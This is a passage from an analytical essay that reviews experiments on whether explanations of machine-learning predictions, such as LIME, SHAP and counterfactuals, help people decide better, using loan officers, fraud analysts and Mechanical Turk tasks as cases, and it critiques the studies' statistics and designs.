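*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld) argues that explanations help with decisions to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer. In one example, a model predicts that a maze can be solved and highlights a path. Checking that path is much quicker than searching for one. A person can therefore accept the model's correct answers and work only on the rest, so the two together may do better than either alone, even if the model is less accurate than the person.

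Fok and Weld's claim is about complementary performance, where people with the model's help do better than either people or the model alone, and doesn't cover smaller improvements. They list 29 tasks from published studies. People achieved complementary performance in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judge that the explanation allowed verification. They also achieved it in three of the other 24, but in those three they had done so even when shown only the model's predictions and confidence. The pattern is striking, although Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification.

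By this standard, explanations are unlikely to improve lending decisions much. Fok and Weld cite loan applications as a task that may have no demonstrably correct answer. LIME's weights can't show that a particular applicant will repay.

Guo and colleagues reply that verifiability matters only when the explanation directly reveals the state. An explanation can also help people make better use of the features or their private knowledge. In the loan example, perfect foresight would yield 0.880, but 0.105 of that depends on chance, so no one who has only the features can obtain it. The officer can still improve from 0.750 to 0.775 without verifying any outcomes.

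This seems logically right, but the two sides are partly answering different questions. Guo and colleagues' standard suits a bank that will keep its officers anyway and wants to know whether explanations help them. Fok and Weld's standard is more relevant if the bank wants to know whether an officer and a model together can outperform either alone. The formal argument shows only that unverifiable explanations could produce this result, and Guo and colleagues don't offer an experiment in which they did.

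The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, and suggest that highlighting 90% of the path through the maze might be enough. They accept that an explanation can expose an obvious flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on something outside the lung, but expect this to be rare because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons and sometimes reach the right answer for bad ones. But if any evidence about whether the model is correct counts as partial verification, their claim becomes hard to refute.

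### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Guo and colleagues also re-analysed two earlier experiments. In one, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), Mechanical Turk workers tried to tell genuine TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels from fakes written by other workers. The model, a linear classifier, labelled 87% of the test reviews correctly. Each version of the task had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews.

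| What people saw with the review | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The prediction and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the model was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap highlighted the ten words with the largest weights, with darker shades for larger weights. Guo and colleagues call these heatmaps LIME explanations in their main text, but Lai and Tan took the weights directly from the classifier, and the appendix to the re-analysis describes the same procedure. The result is therefore evidence about the classifier's exact feature weights, not LIME's approximations.

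The re-analysis found that heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10 compared with the prediction alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.13), and similar reviews raised it by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11). Heatmaps that highlighted ten words at random, shown to a third group, raised it by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10).

Guo and colleagues estimate that the decisions people made without explanations contained only about a fifth of the available information, and they link the gains to this large room for improvement. But their figures imply that an ideal reasoner would get nearly every review right, compared with 87% for the model. That seems too high for this task, and grouping similar reviews may not have removed all of the overfitting.

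### What the random highlights imply

Random highlights probably helped the workers by making the model's prediction more convincing. The model was far more accurate than the workers, so anything that made them follow it more often would improve their results. The workers can't have used the highlights to judge the model's reasons, because random highlights contain no information about them.

Lai and Tan also found that people followed the model 78.7% of the time with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones. Someone who followed an 87% accurate model 78.7% of the time, with no idea when it was wrong, would be right about 71.2% of the time. People with real heatmaps were right 72.5% of the time. For random heatmaps, the same calculation gives 67.3%, and the actual figure was about 69%. Nearly all of the accuracy in both groups can therefore come from how often people followed the model, without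 any skill in spotting its mistakes.

Lai and Tan think the real heatmaps were more than a placebo, because people followed the model significantly more often with them than with random ones. That suggests people responded to which words the heatmap highlighted, but it doesn't show that they learned when to reject a prediction. People followed correct predictions significantly more often than incorrect ones when the heatmaps were random, but not when they were real.

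Other results from the experiment point to persuasion. A sentence about the model's accuracy worked at least as well as a heatmap. Even when Lai and Tan falsely told people that the model was only 50% accurate, those people followed it more and got more reviews right than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. This effect largely disappeared when the statement added that the model was correct 5 out of 10 times.

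A positive behavioural value therefore does not show that people understood the explanation, or that its content helped them. The bank may not care why decisions improved if its model is reliably better than its officers. But if persuasion produced the improvement, the benefit should disappear when the model is no better than the people it advises.

### When the model is no better than the person

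The other re-analysed experiment comes close to testing this. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. They chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews so that the model classified 84% of them correctly, close to people's accuracy when working alone. Each version of the task had about 100 participants, who earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, so copying the model would not be enough to earn it.

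Everyone who had the model's help saw its prediction and its confidence. Some also saw words that LIME picked out, either for the predicted class only or for both classes. An adaptive version showed explanations for both classes only when the model was less confident. In another version, one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the prediction and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights for the predicted class. None of the explanations significantly improved on showing confidence. The re-analysis by Guo and colleagues gives the same picture:

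| Explanation | Change in accuracy, books | Change in accuracy, beer |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, predicted class | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| LIME, both classes | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Adaptive | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Chosen by hand | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The small loss from explaining both classes of beer review is probably real, since its 95% interval runs from −0.03 to −0.01.

These averages combine opposite effects. On the beer reviews, highlighting words for the predicted class made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if the highlights persuaded people to accept the prediction. On the book reviews, people who saw the highlights did about 5 points better when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on books were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less.

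Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the model. Bansal and colleagues coded 409 comments about how participants had used the model's help, and 138 mentioned using an explanation. Only 17 described using it to check the model's reasoning, while 29 said it helped them read faster. The researchers also ran a version of the experiment with law school admission questions and written justifications, and again found no significant gain over showing the model's confidence.

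Guo and colleagues write that their framework would have predicted these results, because nearly all of the explanations added almost no information to what people's own decisions already contained. That is a reasonable warning sign, but they made the comparison after the results were known, and it covers only the information in the explanations themselves. They acknowledge that an explanation can also help people use the features better, and with 89% of the beer reviews judged correctly, there was still some room for that. The random heatmaps show the same weakness, since accuracy rose by 0.07 even though the choice of words gave people no information about whether a review was fake.

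A persuasive explanation can make a bank's good officers worse. Suppose the bank's model wrongly approves 20% of the risky group and wrongly refuses 20% of the safe group. Always following it then yields 0.725. If a tidy list of weights persuades an officer who earns 0.750 to always follow the model, the bank loses 0.025 per application, as much as a perfect explanation could have gained.

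## Testing whether people decide better

To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to let people decide with and without it, then compare both sets of decisions with what happened. A bank could do this by giving its officers old loan files, recording which loans they would approve, and looking up who repaid.

### What to compare

A complete experiment would have five arms, as researchers call the conditions they compare.

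| Arm | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Officers with the loan file | How well they decide unaided |
| The model alone | What the bank would get by always following it |
| Officers with the file and the prediction | What the prediction adds |
| Officers with the file, the prediction and an explanation | What the explanation adds to the prediction |
| Officers with the file, the prediction and a meaningless explanation | Whether any list of features would have done as well |

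Many studies leave some of these out. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues describe a 2018 trial in which five anaesthesiologists used a model with SHAP explanations to detect the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with the system than without it, but none of them saw the predictions without the explanations, so the trial cannot show whether the explanations helped.

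The meaningless explanation works like a placebo in a drug trial. It could list randomly chosen features in the same format as the real explanation. This arm matters because even explanations that contain no information can raise accuracy, as Lai and Tan's random highlights did.

The test must include some loan files that the model gets wrong. Otherwise people would do best by following every prediction, and any explanation that persuaded them to do so would look helpful. The bank must also know how each loan turned out. It only knows this for loans it made, so the results apply mainly to the kind of applicant it used to approve.

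Researchers can also ask people to decide before they see the prediction, then let them change their answer. This separates people who were persuaded from those who already agreed with the model, but it may also change how people decide. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on ways to make people think before they accept a prediction, including having them decide first. These methods reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less.

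Researchers often use proxy tasks, such as asking people to predict the model's output, instead of testing real decisions. According to Spillner and colleagues, an earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found that neither results on proxy tasks nor people's opinions of the explanations predicted results on the actual decision task.

### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 old loan files. One group of officers judges the files with only the model's prediction, and then a similar group judges them with both the prediction and an explanation.

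| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong predictions followed | 10 of 20 (50%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Agreement with the model | 78% | 93% |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 79% |

An officer decides correctly when she follows a right prediction or rejects a wrong one, so the scores are 68 + 10 = 78 and 76 + 3 = 79. Agreement rises by 15 points, but accuracy by only 1. A bank that measured only agreement would think the explanation had worked very well, although the officers are still slightly less accurate than the model alone.

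The explanation also made them worse at spotting the model's mistakes. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions, which measures how well they distinguish the two, fell from 35 points to 10. They gained eight correct decisions by accepting more right predictions and lost seven by accepting more wrong ones, so their accuracy rose only because the model makes few mistakes.

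The same behaviour would look harmful with a different mix of cases. If the model were wrong about half the files and officers followed right and wrong predictions at the same rates as before, their accuracy would fall from 67.5% to 55%. The explanation neither raises nor lowers accuracy when the model is right about 78% of the time.

Including extra wrong predictions still makes sense, because with only 20 the estimate of overreliance is imprecise. The bank can then weight the two rates by how often its model is right and wrong in practice. This assumes that officers don't become more suspicious when they see more mistakes, which they might.

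### How many decisions it takes

The number of decisions needed in each arm is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies in the two arms. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect the rise from 78% to 79%, the bank would need about 26,500 decisions per arm. A rise to 83% would take about 980.

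The change in overreliance is much easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 50% to 85% takes about 25 wrong predictions per arm, or about 125 files per arm if the model is wrong about a fifth of them. So a small experiment could show that an explanation misleads officers, even though it would be too small to detect the one-point gain in accuracy.

The formula treats all decisions as independent, but some officers are better than others. If each officer judges 20 files and the correlation between results from the same officer is 0.05, the bank needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many decisions. That raises the number in each arm from 980 to about 1,910, which requires 96 officers per arm.

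Few banks could spare that many officers. Each officer could instead work in every arm, on different files, so that differences between officers largely cancel out. But an officer will carry what she learned from the explanations into later work without them, so the bank should vary the order of the arms from one officer to the next.

### LIME and professional fraud analysts

The tests closest to the officer's situation come from fraud detection. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional analysts who decide whether an online shop should accept a payment. A random forest gives each payment a risk score, and the analysts review those with inconclusive scores.

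The analysts first judged payments from the transaction data alone, then from the data and the model's score. In the last stage, they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it.

| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Average time |
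|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s |

The score seems to have made the analysts faster but less accurate, and adding explanations seems to have restored much of the lost accuracy. The evidence for both changes in accuracy is weak. The drop from 62.0% to 51.0% had a p-value of 0.08 and counted as significant only because the researchers used a 10% threshold. None of the explanations did significantly better than the score alone. For LIME, a rough 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 17.

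Some of the pattern also comes from the choice of payments. The researchers wanted half of the payments to be frauds, but the published rates imply that 46% were frauds in the data-only stage and 53% in the next stage. The analysts approved most payments, so they scored lower when there were more frauds. With an even split in every stage, the accuracies would have been 60.1% with data alone, 52.7% with the score and 58.5% with LIME.

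All the payments came from the range where the model was unsure, so its score gave the analysts little information. The analysts also all went through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

LIME's explanations varied little. They used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in 90% of the explanations. The analysts rated LIME significantly lower than the other two methods for helping them decide faster, but their decisions were no worse with it. Their opinions were again a poor guide to how well they decided.

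Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. Each arm had 500 new payments, about 15% of them fraudulent, as in the shop's real data. Analysts could also pass a payment to a senior colleague. One placebo arm showed random features, and the other showed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's time stamp.

The researchers also replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. A missed fraud cost three times the value of the payment, partly because it could attract more fraud. Blocking a legitimate payment cost 0.8 times its value, since the customer might pay another way or come back later.

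| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 s |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 s |

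LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest losses in the experiment, although neither differed significantly from the results with the score alone. Accuracy is a weak measure here because an analyst who approved every payment would have been right about 85% of the time and caught no frauds. It has the same weakness in bank lending if most borrowers repay.

None of the real explanations reduced losses or did better than the placebos. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also slowed the analysts down by about 15 seconds per payment. The analysts felt more confident with real explanations than with the score alone, and they recognised that the placebo lists of features were poor.

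Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of the earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, which they say found that explanations significantly improved accuracy. But Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The two experiments agree more than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest, because both are compatible with LIME adding either nothing or a few points of accuracy.

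Only three analysts took part, so the results may not hold for other people. The follow-up also showed all the explanations after the score-only arm, with SHAP first and the placebos last, so the analysts had time to learn to ignore unhelpful lists. Even so, these were professionals making their usual decisions about tabular data with LIME itself, and the results give no reason to expect that showing LIME's weights to the loan officer would improve decisions.

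### What counterfactuals did for decisions

Röber and colleagues had 236 people on Mechanical Turk estimate Dutch house prices using a random forest's predictions. The study compared four conditions: no explanation, SHAP feature importance scores, a point counterfactual and an interval counterfactual. The counterfactuals described changes to the house that would lower the model's estimate by €50,000.

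In the first 20 rounds, participants saw the details of a house, the model's prediction and any explanation their group received. They estimated the true price and then learned it. The table compares each group's error with that of the group without explanations, after adjusting for gender, education and age. The differences are on a transformed scale, so they are not amounts in euros.

| Explanation | Difference in error | p-value |
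|---|---|---|
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below 0.05 |
| Point counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Feature importance | −0.097 | 0.163 |

Only interval counterfactuals did significantly better than no explanation. Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior, but they also report no significant differences between the explanation types. Intervals reduced the error by only 0.041 more than points did, and the published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.07 for such a difference. Intervals and points could easily be equally useful, with their results falling just on either side of the significance threshold.

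The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one explanation type and measured that person repeatedly. They therefore compared explanation types across different people, about 59 in each group, and differences in ability add to the uncertainty. The abstract describes the design as within-subjects, which would normally mean that each person tried every type.

In the next 20 rounds, participants estimated prices without seeing a prediction or explanation first. The groups did equally well, so any benefit from the intervals seems to have lasted only while people could see them alongside the prediction.

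Finally, in each of 30 rounds, participants chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the model do it. Those who had seen intervals chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations when all ten features of the house were visible, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of them.

Participants generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the model more often was probably sensible. But the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy. If intervals simply make people trust a model more, they would also increase trust in an inaccurate model. Men relied on the model less than women and made larger errors, a difference that none of the recorded background variables explained.

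*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared counterfactuals with LIME on loan applications. The 179 participants were students, researchers and people recruited online, and most had never worked with explanation methods. The applications came from a Dutch financial institution, but the researchers added artificial features such as income and credit score.

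Each participant judged four applications, two of which the model had got wrong. They decided once after seeing the prediction and again after seeing an explanation from LIME, Anchor or the counterfactual method DiCE. The researchers told half the participants that the model was 96% accurate and the other half that it was 63% accurate. Both groups used the same model, which was actually 85% accurate.

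People who saw counterfactuals improved by an average of 0.31 correct decisions out of four, a statistically significant gain. Those who saw LIME or Anchor did not improve significantly. The researchers conclude that counterfactuals help people identify wrong predictions, though participants were less satisfied with them than with the other explanations.

There are good reasons to doubt this result. Everyone who reconsidered the applications saw an explanation, so a second look alone could account for some of the gain. Most of the gain came from people who believed the model was 63% accurate, and the figures for that group don't fit the study's design.

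| Counterfactual group | Correct before | Correct after | Agreed with the model before | Agreed with the model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told 96% | 1.70 | 1.85 | 3.59 | 3.41 |
| Told 63% | 2.39 | 2.84 | 3.16 | 3.48 |

After the explanation, the second group agreed with an average of 3.48 of the four predictions. Only two predictions were right, so participants must have agreed with at least 1.48 wrong ones on average. Their average score could then be at most 2.52, but the paper reports 2.84. Either a figure is wrong or the scoring differed from the description. Until that is clear, the experiment is weak evidence that counterfactuals improve decisions.

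The group told 96% had the highest agreement and the lowest score. The counterfactuals don't readily explain this, because these participants already agreed with 3.59 predictions and got only 1.70 decisions right, on average, before they saw one. With about 30 people in each group, the difference may have been due to chance.

Before seeing any explanation, people who were told that the model was less accurate made significantly better decisions. Their suspicion helped because half of the predictions were wrong. In a bank where the model really is right 85% of the time, the same suspicion could make decisions worse.

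### Whether people read the explanation

Spillner and colleagues set out to study how the presentation of explanations affects trust. They found in their data that many participants had hardly read the explanations, so they turned the study into an exploratory analysis of attention.

The 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged 15 students, giving a first answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and a final answer afterwards. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Three of the four groups also saw which features had been important, as highlighted data, a bar chart or text. Accuracy rose from 65.5% for first answers to 72.3% for final answers. A participant who always followed the AI would have scored 73.3%.

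In a later round, the researchers gave people an explanation with a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of those who took this test and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. In 45% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

Participants who answered quickly were about as accurate as those who took longer, so these participants were not simply careless. The hidden instruction also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. In general, people spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them. A loan officer might also spend less time on a suggestion that matches her own answer, and could then miss a mistake that she and the model both made.

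When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their answer 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Ideally, these figures would be 100% and 0%. Among people without experience of AI who read text explanations, the figures were 77% and 73%, so the text persuaded them to change their answer but hardly helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

The odds of changing an answer were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. But the text and bar chart groups took part in the later round, after the researchers had replaced their preset suggestions with a real model, so some of the difference could come from the new suggestions.

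### Parole decisions and the number of cases

Explanations might also make decisions fairer without making them more accurate. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 non-experts who decided whether to grant parole. Charts showed how biased the AI was against an ethnic group and how much each feature contributed to the bias. The researchers generated the charts from random numbers, and the AI's recommendations were right exactly half the time.

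Each person made some decisions alone, some with recommendations and some with recommendations and charts. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, but the differences in accuracy between groups of candidates shrank.

| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
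| Gap expected from an unbiased person | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer. The last row of the table, which is an original calculation, suggests another explanation. It assumes that people are 60% accurate for both groups. Someone who judges four candidates from each group will still often get more right in one group than in the other by chance. With 16 from each, chance differences are smaller. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction, so these differences did not cancel out.

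The reported gaps shrank about as much as chance alone would predict. The researchers say that the different numbers of questions had no significant effect in a simulation before the study. That result is hard to reconcile with this calculation, and giving everyone the same number of cases in each arm would have been safer.

They also report that the proportion of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% to 63%. The 45% is odd, because half of the candidates had reoffended, and people who are right 60% of the time should be right in more than half of their denials. The average may have counted participants who denied nobody as 0%. Participants would deny nobody more often with 8 decisions than with 32, so the rise may not reflect better judgement.

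### The average over many experiments

Single experiments are often too small to show much, so in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, and an experiment with several conditions could contribute several effect sizes. MIT Sloan reports that the paper later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

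They expressed results as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by how much individual results vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). This second gap was slightly larger for decisions between fixed options, like approving or refusing a loan (g = −0.27).

Explanations made no significant difference to either result, and neither did showing the AI's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both. This seems premature for explanations, because the meta-analysis mostly compares experiments that differ in many other ways, and those differences could easily hide a small benefit. The effect sizes varied enormously, and the researchers suspect that explanations may interact with other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had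 too few studies to test this.

Who was better at the task mattered much more. People and the AI together did better than either alone when people were better (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
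|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. If so, a bank should find out whether its officers or its model make better decisions before it designs explanations. The officers' chance of improving on the model may depend more on their own knowledge than on whether they see LIME's weights or a counterfactual.

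### Reading a weak result

The evidence only partly supports the common conclusion that an explanation is bad if it doesn't improve decisions. LIME's lists in the first fraud experiment were repetitive, and after the follow-up the analysts said they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and a screen that used the explanations to direct them to the relevant data. A better explanation might provide that. But TreeInterpreter used nearly all of the model's features, and it did not improve decisions either.

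None of these experiments tested Growing Spheres. Röber and colleagues used optimisation methods and kept features such as the postcode fixed, while Chae and colleagues used DiCE. Growing Spheres can include changes that aren't needed to alter the model's prediction, which would make its explanations harder to use. It may therefore help people even less than the counterfactual methods tested, which had modest results, although it could do as well with the unnecessary changes removed.

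The task may also have been unsuitable. Four loan applications with partly artificial data give people little chance to use what they know, and fraud analysts don't normally work with payments of which half are frauds. An explanation that fails in such tests might still help at work. The fraud studies give little reason to expect this, because LIME still had no measurable benefit when the researchers made the task more realistic.

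Inattention probably explains part of the result in Spillner and colleagues' study, where many people had no time to read a full explanation. It's less convincing as a reason for the fraud analysts' result. They took longer when they had SHAP or TreeInterpreter explanations, which suggests they read them, but they still did no better.

Having little room for improvement may also have limited the gains in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. It cannot explain the result of the student experiment, because simple models predicted the students' outcomes with more than 95% accuracy from the same kind of data, while people with AI reached only 72%. The fraud analysts caught about half of the frauds at best, but nobody knows how many more they could have found from the data.

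Many of the experiments were also too small to detect a useful benefit. Jesus and colleagues planned theirs to detect a difference of 15 points. By the earlier formula, they would have needed about 1,560 payments in each arm to detect a rise from 51% to 56%, five times as many as they used. A result like theirs may make very large gains unlikely, but it leaves the bank uncertain about small ones.

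A bank can collect evidence to distinguish these possibilities in its own test. It can estimate the best possible payoff from its records beforehand, record how long officers look at each explanation, and ask some of them afterwards which feature the explanation listed first. If there is room to improve and the officers remember the explanations but still decide no better than with a random list, the bank should change what the explanations contain. If the officers don't remember the explanations, the bank could first try showing them only when the officer and the model disagree, since people seem most willing to read them then.
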